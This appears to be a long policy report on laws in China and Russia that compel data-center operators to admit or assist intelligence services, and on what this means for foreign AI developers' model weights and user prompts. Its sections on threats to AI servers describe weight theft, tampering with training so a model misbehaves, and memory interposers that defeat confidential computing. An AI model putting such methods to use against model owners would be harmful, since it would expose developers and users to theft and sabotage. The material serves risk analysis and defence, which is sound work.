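# Host-country laws that compel data-center operators to admit or assist intelligence services

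## What a host state can demand from a data center

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power, cooling and network lines they need. It is subject to the law of the country where it stands, called the host state. The host state can use its law to make the company that runs the data center hand over files, connect monitoring equipment or unlock a door, and it may also forbid the company to tell its customers. Compelled access is access that the law requires a company to give, whether or not the customer knows.

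Police and intelligence services used such powers long before anyone trained a large AI model. Some data centers now hold these models, and developers rent capacity far from home. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips they reach remotely in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suspects that they avoid data centers in the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. An American developer would weigh the same risk when considering a data center in China.

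### Who owns what, and who gets the order

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an AI developer in one country rents servers in another from a local company. The company owns and runs the building, owns the servers, employs the technicians and decides who can enter. The developer may never visit. It loads its model and serves its users over the network, and it keeps the passwords and master encryption keys in its own country. The developer is the tenant, and the local company is the operator, meaning the company whose staff run the building or the servers and control who enters.

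A host state will normally send its order to the operator, because the tenant may have no office in the country and no staff there to summon. The operator has managers who live locally, a business to lose and the physical means to comply. It cannot decrypt the tenant's disks without the tenant's keys, but the operator or the state can still open the rack.

In colocation, the tenant owns its servers and leases only the racks, power and cooling. Sara Shah, a former US Commerce Department official, and Tal Feldman say colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) describe short-term local contractors who constantly swap servers during maintenance. They argue that a technician with regular access could plant a device or replace a part, though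 they cite no case of a contractor doing so, and their main fear is a Chinese tenant one rack away. A host state could order a technician to use that same access. In some arrangements, a cloud company leases the hall from the local company and rents servers to the developer, so the state can choose whichever of the two operators is easier to pressure.

The operator may also be foreign. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-center projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. It defined an operator as a company that ran the site or provided cloud services there. Weighted by investment, foreign companies operated about 53 percent of the projects and domestic companies 11 percent. The paper identified no operator for the remaining 36 percent, so the domestic share could be much higher.

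A state can claim jurisdiction over whatever happens on its territory, including in a data center run by a foreign company. The operator's home state can also claim authority over its own companies wherever they work, and the country where the users live may make a third claim. Richardson and colleagues stress that having a claim does not guarantee control, and that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. When the demand is for physical entry, though, the host state has an obvious advantage over the other two because its officers can go to the building.

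### Stored data, network traffic and physical access

Debates about "government access" tend to run together three demands that work quite differently.

A state can demand stored data, such as customer records, logs, or the contents of a disk. The operator copies the data and sends it, so no official needs to enter the building. This power is routine. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, provides for it, and by early 2022 more than 90 states had given their authorities powers to secure electronic evidence broadly in line with the treaty, according to the introduction to a special edition of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*. The treaty's version is fairly narrow. Eurojust's *Production orders under Article 18 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2024), a guide from the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, ties such orders to "specific criminal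 investigations or proceedings", a limit that intelligence laws need not have.

A state can instead demand network traffic as it moves. The operator, or the telecom company that serves the building, copies the traffic to the security service using equipment on the line, outside the tenant's server. If the tenant encrypts its connections properly, the service gets scrambled content and a record of which machines exchanged data, when they did so, and how much they exchanged.

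Physical access means that the state's agents, or technicians acting for them, reach the machine itself. They can remove a disk, attach a device or replace a component.

A host state can alter hardware through the data center only if it has physical access. Orders for stored data and interception orders give the state a copy of the data and leave the server unchanged. Adding a circuit to a board requires someone to open the case. In its study of how to protect AI models from theft, the American research organization RAND (2024) classifies 38 methods of attack, placing wiretaps under access to data and networks and physical access to systems in a separate category.

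The British telecom company BT says in its *UK and global legal information* that British law lets authorities interfere with equipment, including servers, to obtain information. An agency that hacks a server from outside can change its software without a technician's help, but it cannot solder a part onto the board.

A law that admits officials to a data center for one purpose may also give them an opportunity to tamper with its servers. The Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty lists production orders (Article 18), search and seizure of stored data (Article 19), collection of traffic data (Article 20) and interception of content (Article 21) as separate powers, and none of those headings concerns altering a machine. Yet a search can bring officers into the server room. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human-rights groups, investors and academics, uses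 the term "direct access" for arrangements that let authorities reach data without asking the company each time. Examples in its *Defining Direct Access* (2021) include laws that require network operators to admit officials to their facilities or to install equipment for the state. The Initiative is concerned with the bulk extraction of users' data and does not discuss tampering with servers. But officials with a right to enter the server room are already past the locks and guards, so they can get to a tenant's machines even if the law does not mention altering them.

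### What an AI server holds

The most valuable thing on the developer's rented servers is probably the set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND compares costs to show why theft pays. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These 2024 figures are out of date, but they show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one. RAND notes that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which gives a developer a better chance of noticing an unauthorized copy. But if someone carries a disk out of the data center, the weights never cross the network that the developer monitors.

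A host state could also demand prompts, the text and files that users send to the model. These can include source code, legal drafts or medical questions. A security service with no interest in building AI might well want them more than the weights, especially if local officials or dissidents use the service. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for facilities that run finished models, lists such data with weights and algorithms as assets to protect from disclosure and alteration.

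An intruder who can write to the system during training might change the data or the weights so that the finished model misbehaves in chosen situations. On a server that answers users, the intruder might change the answers. Unlike theft, which leaves the developer's model working as intended, alteration leaves the developer trusting a compromised model. The 2024 RAND study is deliberately limited to theft, so its estimates of what attackers can do don't apply to sabotage. Copying stored files doesn't alter a model, though the copy may help someone plan the change.

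Developers who don't fully trust a data center's operator can use confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and isolate it from the operator. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network connection, but a processor has to work on readable data. Confidential computing is meant to stop the operator's system software from reading that data during processing.

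Attestation lets the tenant check whether the protection is switched on. The chip signs a statement of what hardware and software is running, and a remote party checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. In the running example, the developer would request this statement from abroad and release the key to its weights only if the signature was valid and the statement listed the expected hardware and software.

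A memory interposer is a small circuit placed between the processor and a memory module to record or alter what passes between them. It exploits the weakest point in the chip's protection. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for more secure memory, assumes that the processor chip is safe but that an attacker can target the memory modules and the wires leading to them. Someone must install the interposer by hand, and *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) includes a cloud provider's own employees among the possible attackers.

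Researchers showed in 2025 that interposers can extract secrets from current confidential-computing chips. One proposed response is to prove that a server is in a well-guarded place. Ordinary attestation shows that the chip is genuine but not who manages the machine, so Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, suggests that the managing organization add its own certificate for each processor. This makes sense against a criminal who passes off his own machine as part of a reputable data center. But Sakurai, who works for a Japanese company in this field, excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines, and leaves physical security to the organization. In the running example, that organization is the operator under the state's order, so an accurate certificate would not make the developer any safer.

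RAND gives a similar warning about its own analysis of state attackers, most of which assumes a foreign country stealing in secret. It expects a "significantly harder time" for organizations based in countries where intelligence services use state power domestically. The warning is about where the developer is based, but the reasoning seems to apply just as well to servers the developer rents abroad.

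### Six questions to ask of any such law

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns in general terms that host governments may be able to make companies "disclose data or alter operations". How far a particular law goes depends on its wording and on who enforces it. Six questions reveal most of the differences between laws.

1. Whom does the law bind? A statute for telecom carriers may miss a company that only leases racks. One that covers every organization and citizen reaches the operator, its contractors and the individual technician. It may reach the tenant too, if the tenant has a local subsidiary.
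2. What can it require? An entry power lets a service go into premises, with or without the occupier's consent. A power to require installation puts equipment in the building. An assistance duty obliges people to help the service with its task, and this can matter more than entry, because an agent alone in a hall of near-identical machines doesn't know which ones the developer rents. The technician does.
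3. Who authorizes the demand? It might be a judge, a minister or an officer of the service that wants the access. Someone outside the service can refuse, or narrow the order to one customer or one machine.
4. Does it impose secrecy? A secrecy duty is a legal ban on telling anyone, including the tenant, about the demand. The developer may have a contract that promises notice of any government access, but the operator will break that promise if keeping it is a crime.
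5. What does refusal cost? A large company can absorb a fine, and may even prefer one to losing a major customer. The loss of its operating license is another matter, as is prison for the manager who said no.
6. Can anyone challenge the order? Much depends on whether the operator can go to court before it complies. If the order is secret, only the operator knows there is anything to challenge, and it has less at stake than the tenant whose model is on the server.

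A right of appeal is of little use if the operator never sees the order, as often happens when intelligence services have direct access to its systems. The Global Network Initiative objects to direct access largely because it leaves companies unable to scrutinize a demand, question it or notify the user.

### Four legal forms

States have arrived at four main ways of getting this access, and some use more than one.

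A general duty to assist requires organizations or citizens to support the intelligence services when asked, without specifying what kinds of help they may have to give. China's intelligence law is the best-known example. In the running example, an officer could ask the operator's manager for a badge and an hour with a technician, and the manager would struggle to find grounds in the statute to refuse.

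Some laws specify in advance the technical access an operator must provide. Russia's SORM system requires operators to permanently install interception equipment and connect it to the security service. The service can then collect traffic without making a new request to the operator, whose staff may not know when it does so. The equipment gives access to the network line but not to the tenant's server.

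If the government or a sovereign fund owns the operator, as can happen in the Gulf, the state may not need a statute to control it, because it can give instructions through the board or the chief executive. None of the six questions then has a clear answer, because there may be no order to authorize or contest. An outsider would also struggle to tell an intelligence request from ordinary management.

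The United States, Britain and other democracies usually compel data-center operators through orders served case by case. An official body issues a warrant or notice to a named company, for a stated purpose, under rules on approval and appeal. The operator's lawyers can read the order, but the tenant may never learn of it. Some of these orders can require technical help that goes well beyond copying files.

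## A general duty to assist: China's intelligence and security laws

China's legislature adopted the National Intelligence Law on June 27, 2017, and it took effect the next day. Most foreign debate about it concerns one sentence in Article 7, which obliges organizations and citizens to help the intelligence services. A company running a data center in China is also subject to the law's later articles on entry and equipment. A cybersecurity law, a counterespionage law and a set of police inspection rules also apply, and they deal with computers much more directly.

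### What the Intelligence Law requires

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) has 32 articles. Article 5 gives the law's powers to the intelligence arms of the state security organs, the police and the military. The law names no agency, but the state security organs answer to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counterespionage service, and the police answer to the Ministry of Public Security.

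Article 7 requires citizens and organizations to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese policing, translates it in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). It also requires them to keep secret whatever they learn of that work. Both duties therefore apply to a data-center operator's staff.

Article 7 requires no specific act, but Article 14 lets the agencies demand "needed support, assistance, and cooperation" from organizations and citizens, without listing what they can ask for. Handing over a customer list or pointing out a foreign customer's servers would be assistance. Neither article mentions altering a customer's machine or rules it out.

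Article 16 lets officials with the right documents "enter relevant restricted areas and venues", question people and "read or collect relevant files, materials or items". The quoted wording comes from *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, which the Canadian intelligence service published. Presumably, a server hall behind a badge reader counts as a restricted area and a disk counts as an item.

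Article 17 lets officials use or requisition an organization's vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings and, where necessary, set up workplaces, equipment and facilities. Afterwards they must return what they took or restore it to its original state, pay the prescribed fees and compensate the owner for any loss. This is the closest the law comes to permitting officials to install something in a data center. But the duty to restore suggests that the drafters had a temporary post in mind, such as a borrowed room overlooking a suspect's office. The Canadian paper describes the power as covering "ad hoc operational facilities", which seems to reflect the same interpretation. A circuit hidden permanently in a foreign customer's server therefore fits the article badly.

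Article 15 would give a service that wanted to hide a device a better legal basis, because it permits "technical reconnaissance measures" after strict approval procedures. The law leaves the measures and the procedures to other state regulations. The service could then use Article 14 to obtain a technician's help. This is an inference from how the articles fit together, because Article 15 doesn't mention servers or hardware.

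Article 28 penalizes anyone who obstructs intelligence work. The intelligence agency can recommend that the person's employer impose discipline, or the police or state security organs can issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. Obstruction that amounts to a crime leads to prosecution. Article 29 sets much the same penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work. Neither article fines the company, so the pressure falls on whichever manager or technician is on shift when the officers arrive.

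The law also has articles that protect people from the agencies. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organizations. Article 19 forbids officials to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and Article 31 makes them liable if they do. Article 27 lets any individual or organization report abuses and forbids retaliation against those who do. Amnesty International reviewed a draft that already included the human rights clause and still concluded that many of its provisions would breach China's obligations on privacy and free expression. As Tanner points out, the final law contains no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over one, and a company may have to take its complaint to the agency it is complaining about.

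### The dispute over Article 7

Tanner describes the 2017 law as a move from defense to offense. China's 2014 Counterespionage Law obliged companies and other bodies to prevent and stop espionage, which meant helping the state catch foreign spies. The 2017 law obliges them to help China's own services gather intelligence. He thinks the powers of entry and requisition, which drew most of the early press coverage, were largely not new, because the 2014 law and the Cybersecurity Law had already granted similar powers.

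The text supports his view of the law's purpose. Under Article 2, intelligence work is meant to inform major national decisions as well as avert threats, and a government can want information for such decisions even when it isn't under attack. Article 10 lets the agencies work at home and abroad. Tanner adds that Article 2 adopts Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, under which almost any economic, social or technological matter can qualify.

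Gu Bin, a Chinese legal scholar, disagrees and says the law doesn't authorize pre-emptive spying. The phrase "according to law" in Article 7 and the limits in Articles 8 and 19 give this reading some support. Article 11 also directs the agencies toward foreign-backed acts that endanger China's security, which sounds defensive. But Articles 2 and 10 are hard to reconcile with a purely defensive statute unless some other regulation narrows them. Gu's position is stronger on the question of who has to act first. Article 14 requires the agency to ask, and neither it nor Article 7 requires an operator to search a tenant's servers on its own initiative and report what it finds.

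The phrase "according to law" probably protects a company less than it seems to. It could mean that an organization owes only the kinds of help that another law specifies, in which case an operator could ask the officer to name that law. It could also mean only that the intelligence work itself must be lawful. The operator could then ask only whether the officer was acting within his powers, and would struggle to judge the answer. The law defines neither "intelligence" nor "intelligence work", and Tanner warns that officials may keep the implementing regulations secret.

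The drafting history doesn't settle much either. A May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" and social "groups" among those who had to help, and the final text dropped both words. Foreign companies could still be covered, because a company is an organization in the ordinary sense, and Tanner notes that officials could approach its employees as citizens anyway.

Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, doubts that a Chinese company could refuse, in part because he doesn't expect the wording of a statute to restrain the security services. The wording of the Intelligence Law is itself less clear. No article gives anyone a right to refuse, and the law doesn't distinguish obstruction, which it punishes, from a mere failure to assist. But it doesn't explicitly forbid refusal, whereas under Article 32 of China's current Counterespionage Law, people and organizations asked for information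 in an espionage investigation "may not refuse". A lawyer could argue that the legislature knew how to write such a ban and left it out of the Intelligence Law. It might be difficult to find a lawyer willing to argue this, because 2016 rules, which Tanner also mentions, punish Chinese lawyers for statements or actions deemed to threaten national security.

According to the Canadian paper, the law mostly wrote down what the services had long done, including compelling citizens to cooperate and commandeering transport and lodging. If so, the dispute matters less, because the operator of a Chinese data center already faced much the same demands in 2016, and a narrow reading of Article 7 wouldn't remove them. The shift Tanner describes would then be more in what the law openly requires of companies than in what officers do.

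The US government has adopted something close to Tanner's reading. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, warns that the law creates "affirmative" responsibilities for Chinese and foreign entities to give the services access or collaborate with them. It adds that the law may force Chinese employees of American companies to assist. The wording is so close to Tanner's, including the word "affirmative", that the notice probably shouldn't count as an independent interpretation. Its last page cautions readers not to rely on it for legal analysis.

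### Laws that deal with computers directly

The Cybersecurity Law has a shorter and more technical assistance duty. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes the amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026. Article 30, formerly Article 28, requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and the state security organs for lawful activities to safeguard national security or investigate crimes. The article doesn't mention military intelligence.

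Article 76 defines a network operator as the owner or manager of a network, or a provider of network services, and a network as a system of computers and related equipment that handles information. A hall of AI servers easily qualifies as a network. A landlord that leases only racks and power might argue that the network belongs to its tenants, though it probably manages one of its own. A foreign developer that owns the servers in the landlord's racks can also count as an operator, because it owns the network. The law applies only in mainland China. As a translator's note explains, its phrase for "within the People's Republic" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so a network in a Hong Kong data center falls outside Article 30.

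Article 23 requires operators to protect network data from leaks, theft and alteration, and Article 24 forbids providers to install malicious programs. An operator whose technician planted a device for a criminal gang would plainly be in trouble under these rules. The law doesn't specify which duty prevails when a state security officer relies on Article 30 to request that a machine be altered.

It's also unclear what penalty an operator now faces for refusing. Under the police rules of 2018, an operator that refused to provide technical support faced punishment under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law as it then stood. CSET's translation of the amended law has no penalty specifically for breaching Article 30. A cautious operator wouldn't rely on that omission, because Article 75 still provides for police penalties and prosecution if a breach of the law amounts to an offense.

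Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in China, and Article 30 requires network operators to help the police and state security. Together, these articles give the intelligence services a good chance of reaching the data. ODNI describes the law as requiring that data stored in China be accessible to those services, but no article in CSET's translation contains that requirement in those terms. A duty to assist on request is weaker than a standing duty to keep all data open to inspection. The difference matters most to a tenant that keeps its own encryption keys, because the operator then has no readable data to hand over.

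ODNI also points to a 2021 regulation that requires companies with business in China to report vulnerabilities they find in their systems to the authorities. The companies can't disclose these flaws publicly or share them overseas until the authorities have completed an assessment. ODNI's notice suggests that this could let the state exploit a flaw before anyone else knows of it. A foreign developer would worry about a weakness in the server software or chip firmware that a Chinese operator discovers, reports as required and can't mention to its tenant.

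The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a revision of the 2014 law, deals more directly with hardware. It puts the state security organs in charge and calls on the police and military to cooperate with them. Under Article 25, officers on a counterespionage assignment can examine an organization's electronic equipment, facilities, programs and tools. If they find a danger to national security, they order the organization to fix it. If the organization refuses, or the danger remains, they can seal or seize the equipment.

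A server that runs a foreign AI model is electronic equipment, and a state security officer might well say that he needed to check it for signs of spying. Article 4 makes that easier by defining espionage broadly, to include the theft or illegal provision of state secrets and of any document or data "related to national security or interests". An inspection would give officers lawful access to the inside of the server. The inspection provision lets them examine the machine and, in some cases, take it away, but it doesn't authorize them to install something and leave it running. Article 37 permits "technical investigative measures" after strict approval but, like Article 15 of the Intelligence Law, doesn't define them.

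This law sets more procedural requirements than the Intelligence Law. Officers need approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above to examine equipment, and they must show their work certificates. Under Article 31, at least two officers must carry out an inspection, search or seizure, and the people concerned sign the record. If the officers search for or seize important evidence, they must film the whole process and keep the recording. This would make it harder to plant a device during an official search, if the officers followed the rule and someone outside the service could see the film. But Article 31 doesn't specifically mention the examination of equipment under Article 25, and it's uncertain whether that counts as an "inspection". An officer who examined a server without seizing it might not have to film the examination.

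### Police inspections of the server room

China's police can enter a data center as part of routine supervision, without a spy case or criminal suspect. DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018), a translation hosted at Stanford University, sets out the rules that applied until the end of September 2026. Local police at county level or above could inspect internet companies, including those that provided data-center services. Each inspection required at least two officers, with police identification and a written notice. They could enter business premises and computer rooms, question managers, copy information related to the inspection and check whether security measures worked.

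One item on their checklist was whether the data center had recorded who placed or rented servers there. That record could also help an intelligence service work out which machines to visit.

Wu Han, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told the South China Morning Post that the 2018 rules would worry foreign companies unfamiliar with China, though he saw little new in them.

The Ministry of Public Security replaced these rules on October 1, 2026. *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026), the ministry's announcement as carried by the state news agency Xinhua, attributes the change to newer laws on data security and personal information. The ministry also promises to coordinate visits with other regulators and to prefer online checks, to reduce the burden on business.

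The American law firm Hunton describes the new rules in *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026). They cover network operators and their contractors, who may be the people swapping parts in a server hall. The police still need two officers, credentials and a written notice for a visit. They may make routine visits at most once a year to operators of critical infrastructure and to networks in the third of China's five security ranks or above. They can bring in outside technical companies, which must be vetted and work under police direction.

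Inspectors now have more power once they are inside. According to Canal 26's *China endurece de manera estricta los controles sobre datos, contenido digital* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the final rules let officers enter data centers and carry out certain technical tests there. The ministry's earlier draft, *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, specified that officers could enter machine rooms, probe for vulnerabilities and run penetration tests (simulated break-ins) during an on-site inspection. Under the 2018 rules, officers on site could look at how the protections were running but had no express power to attack them.

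Someone who brings testing tools into a server room needs more trust than someone who only takes notes, because a contractor with a legitimate reason to connect a laptop could learn how a tenant's machines are set up or change something on a poorly protected one. The draft tried to limit this risk. It required a signed record of each inspection and barred the police from disrupting the operator's business, using what they learned for anything other than cyberspace security, or passing it to other organizations or individuals. It also made contractors who broke into networks or stole data liable to punishment.

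Those safeguards depend on keeping inspection and intelligence separate. But the Ministry of Public Security does both, since the Intelligence Law gives its powers to the police's own intelligence arm as well as to state security. A ban on sharing information with other organizations might not stop an inspector from passing it to an intelligence officer in the same ministry, although using it for intelligence would still violate the draft's limits on what the information can be used for.

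### A foreign developer in a Chinese-run data center

Suppose the AI developer from the running example rents servers in Shanghai from a Chinese operator. The operator is an organization under the Intelligence Law and a network operator under the Cybersecurity Law, and its Chinese technicians have a personal duty to assist as citizens. If the developer opens a Chinese subsidiary, the subsidiary is probably an organization too, because Tanner finds no wording that limits the term to Chinese organizations. A foreign engineer at the site seems to have no duty under Article 7, but officials can still question him under Article 16, which isn't limited to Chinese citizens.

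If the operator is Chinese, keeping the servers outside China removes some of this exposure, but perhaps not all. Article 7's wording has no territorial limit, and the Canadian paper describes the global reach of Chinese companies as an opportunity for the services to gain access abroad. But Chinese officers can't enforce an inspection notice or use their powers of entry and seizure in Frankfurt, so the service would have to rely on the company and its employees.

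In Shanghai, the intelligence services could lawfully enter the data hall, make staff help, examine a server, copy information and, in an espionage case, take the server away. The developer would notice a missing server but might not notice an hour's examination, particularly if the operator reported the downtime as maintenance. None of the laws expressly authorizes secret alteration of a customer's hardware, so a service that wanted to do it would have to rely on the undefined "technical" measures, on the open-ended duty to assist, or on no one questioning its authority.

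None of these procedures involves a judge. Under the Counterespionage Law, a senior officer of the state security organ that wants to examine equipment approves the examination. A police inspection needs a notice from a police body. The Intelligence Law requires approval for technical reconnaissance without identifying who gives it. A senior officer might still refuse a reckless request to avoid a scandal or a quarrel with a provincial government that had sought the investment. But the developer couldn't count on anyone outside the security apparatus reviewing the request first.

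Whether the developer hears about a visit may depend on which officers came. The Intelligence Law and the Counterespionage Law both forbid the operator's staff to reveal what they learn of the services' secret work, and a leak can mean 15 days in detention under the Intelligence Law. The 2018 police inspection rules bound the police and their contractors to confidentiality but didn't forbid a data center to tell customers about inspections. A contract term requiring notice could therefore work for police inspections, but not for intelligence visits.

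An individual would probably face harsher penalties for refusing than the company would, at least under the law as written. A technician who blocks an intelligence officer risks detention or, in a serious case, prosecution. The operator would have to consider less formal consequences, such as problems with its permits or its next inspection.

The operator could complain under Article 27 of the Intelligence Law after the event, but nothing in the article would delay the officers' work in the meantime. Tanner notes that American companies, by contrast, have gone to federal court to challenge US intelligence demands and the secrecy clauses attached to them.

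### Foreign services with Chinese operators

Foreign technology companies have accepted versions of this arrangement for years. In 2018 Apple moved the iCloud accounts of its customers in mainland China to a service run by Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. The encryption keys moved to China as well, though Apple said it alone would control them. A Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's Azure cloud in mainland China. Amazon's cloud has two Chinese operators, Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia.

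These arrangements are public. Because each local partner is a Chinese organization that operates networks, the laws fairly directly allow the state to demand its assistance without contacting anyone in California or Washington state. Apple's partner is also state-owned, which gives officials a second way to instruct it. The main uncertainty is who controls the encryption keys. If Apple controls them as it describes, the partner can hand over a disk but can't decrypt it. But if the keys are stored in hardware inside a building the partner runs, Apple's control depends on how well that hardware resists someone with physical access.

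These arrangements show that Chinese officers have the opportunity to read customers' data or alter machines through the partners, but they are not evidence that officers have done so. iCloud in China is also a different kind of target from a foreign developer's model weights. It holds the photos, messages and backups of Chinese residents, whom the police can investigate in many other ways, whereas the weights might be available to the state nowhere else in the country.

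ODNI's notice, though written to alarm American companies, describes what these laws "may" compel and gives no example of officers using any of them to enter a data center with foreign workloads. Tanner, writing within a month of the Intelligence Law's adoption, could report only a corporate security specialist's fear that officers might turn up at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical help. The Government of Canada's paper lists practices that observers had long seen, such as compelled cooperation and borrowed premises, but no search of a server room. The lack of examples is weak evidence that such entries don't happen, because the operator's staff would be best placed to report one and Article 29 makes it an offense for them to do so.

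## State equipment installed at the operator: Russia's SORM and its copies in Central Asia

Russian law makes operators install equipment in advance that lets the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's main domestic security agency, collect traffic without approaching anyone who works there. A Chinese intelligence officer, by contrast, has to approach someone at the data center. The Russian equipment is called SORM, from the Russian for "System for Operative Investigative Activities". Phone companies and internet providers had to install it first, and a 2023 law extended the duty to companies that rent out servers.

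### How an operator installs SORM

The Telecommunications Industry Dialogue's *Provision of Real-time Lawful Interception Assistance*, a guide that phone companies compiled with the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes Russia's procedure for telecom companies as of 2015. A company must apply to the regional head of the FSB within 60 days of getting its license. The FSB assigns one of its departments to the company, and the two agree on a plan for bringing the network up to the interception standards, which the communications ministry writes in consultation with the security agencies. The company pays for the work and connects its network to a control hub run by the FSB, whose regional office decides what kind of link to use.

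The result is a server with a dedicated line to the FSB's own equipment, according to *Russia's surveillance expansion isn't really about telecoms anymore*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. An encrypted tunnel can keep anyone else from listening in on the line.

The first step remains in newer versions of the system. In written guidance, the FSB tells freight forwarders, who are getting a similar duty, to apply to it once they have registered their business.

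The cheapest equipment costs about 5 million rubles, according to Nikita Tsaplin, who heads the Russian hosting company RUVDS. *Rosja dobiera się do wszystkich danych wrażliwych obywateli* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, quotes him as saying that small companies can't afford this. He expects some of them to pay another company, which already has the equipment, to pass on their data. A tenant's traffic records could then go through a company the tenant has never heard of.

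Officers normally need a judge's permission to intercept communications. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must inform a court within 24 hours and stop if it hasn't approved the interception within 48 hours. The Industry Dialogue found no interception rule that requires the agencies to tell the operator about a court order. Once the equipment is running, officers can select a target from their own hub, and the operator's staff may never know.

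On paper, a judge outside the Russian service can refuse permission, a safeguard that China's intelligence law lacks. But the operator can't check that anyone asked the judge. The Industry Dialogue thought the agencies needed no court order for records of who contacted whom, when and from where, although Russia's Constitutional Court had ruled in 2003 that such records also required a judge's approval. An operator that agreed with the court couldn't insist on that approval, because it doesn't see the individual queries.

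In 2019 UpGuard, an American security firm, found an unprotected storage drive with about 1.7 terabytes of files from the Finnish manufacturer Nokia's work for MTS, a large Russian mobile operator. The files included diagrams and photographs of SORM installations, which outsiders rarely see. Nokia supplied MTS with network equipment and said that it provided only a standard connection for lawful interception, to which other companies' SORM equipment could attach. For a data center, this arrangement means that SORM brings an outside supplier's hardware, and presumably its technicians, into the rooms that house the network equipment.

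### What the European Court found in *Zakharov v. Russia*

Roman Zakharov, who edited an aviation magazine in St Petersburg, sued three mobile operators in 2003. He complained that they had installed equipment that let the FSB intercept every call without a judge's prior approval, and he asked for its removal. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Russian courts rejected his claim. They said he hadn't proved that anyone had listened to his calls, and that the equipment's presence alone didn't interfere with his privacy.

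Zakharov had tried to show that officers intercepted communications before seeking authorization. He produced an October 2002 court order that retroactively authorized wiretaps carried out between April and October 2001. The Russian courts refused to consider the order because it concerned other people. Even officials responsible for supervising the system struggled to find its rules. In 2007, according to a document that Zakharov submitted, an official in the Prosecutor General's Office telephoned a civil-rights group to ask for the unpublished attachments to the ministry's SORM order, because the ministry hadn't provided them.

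The European Court ruled unanimously in his favor in December 2015. It allowed him to challenge the law without proving that he had been a target, because targets of secret surveillance have no way to prove it. It held that Russia's interception rules violated the right to respect for private life.

The Court considered it an important safeguard that officers show their authorization to the communications company before they get the data. SORM gives them direct access without having to show it to anyone, and the Court found such a system "particularly prone to abuse". The Russian rules also prohibited the equipment from logging interceptions, so later inspectors had no independent record to compare with the court orders. They had only the agency's own papers, because Russian law leaves both the order and the supporting material in the agency's exclusive possession.

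The Court said that direct access makes other safeguards more necessary, not that it always violates human rights. It found Russia's safeguards inadequate, from the vague grounds for interception to the weak supervision. It did not find that the FSB had listened to Zakharov, so the judgment is strong evidence that the FSB could intercept without approval but weak evidence of how often it did.

The ruling has little force in Russia today. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and its later laws have extended SORM to more kinds of company. A contract that requires the operator to notify a developer of government access would not help if the FSB used SORM, because even an honest operator would not know about the access. In a country that serves orders case by case, the operator's lawyers would at least see the order.

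### The extension to companies that rent out servers

The State Duma's *Федеральный закон от 31 июля 2023 г. № 406-ФЗ* (Law 406-FZ, 2023) added Article 10.2-1 to Russia's main law on information. The article regulates hosting providers, meaning companies that supply computing power for placing information in a system permanently connected to the internet. A local company that rents AI servers to a foreign developer fits that description.

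Part 3 of the article requires hosting providers to assist the police and security services. The computing power they use must meet requirements that the communications ministry sets in agreement with those services, so that the services can carry out measures allowed by federal laws. Providers must also keep the services' organizational and tactical methods secret. This duty doesn't explicitly ban telling a customer about a particular visit, but a cautious manager would probably treat it as if it did.

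A provider that refuses can lose the right to operate. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, can give a provider up to ten working days to correct a violation. If the provider doesn't, the regulator can remove it from a state register, and since February 1, 2024, only registered providers have been allowed to operate. The register had 566 companies by April 2026, according to The Insider's *Хостинг-провайдеров в России обяжут отказывать в услугах ресурсам* (2026).

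The words "computing power" could create a broader duty than a phone company's duty to adapt its network, since a hosting company's computing power consists of its servers. Read literally, the article would let the ministry require changes to the machines that tenants rent. The rules that followed seem narrower. In 2023 the ministry issued a document on installing SORM equipment at hosting providers, and Meduza found its specifications almost the same as those in a 2026 order about storing users' records and passing them to the FSB. A provider could probably satisfy such rules by adding a separate device or extra software, without changing tenants' servers.

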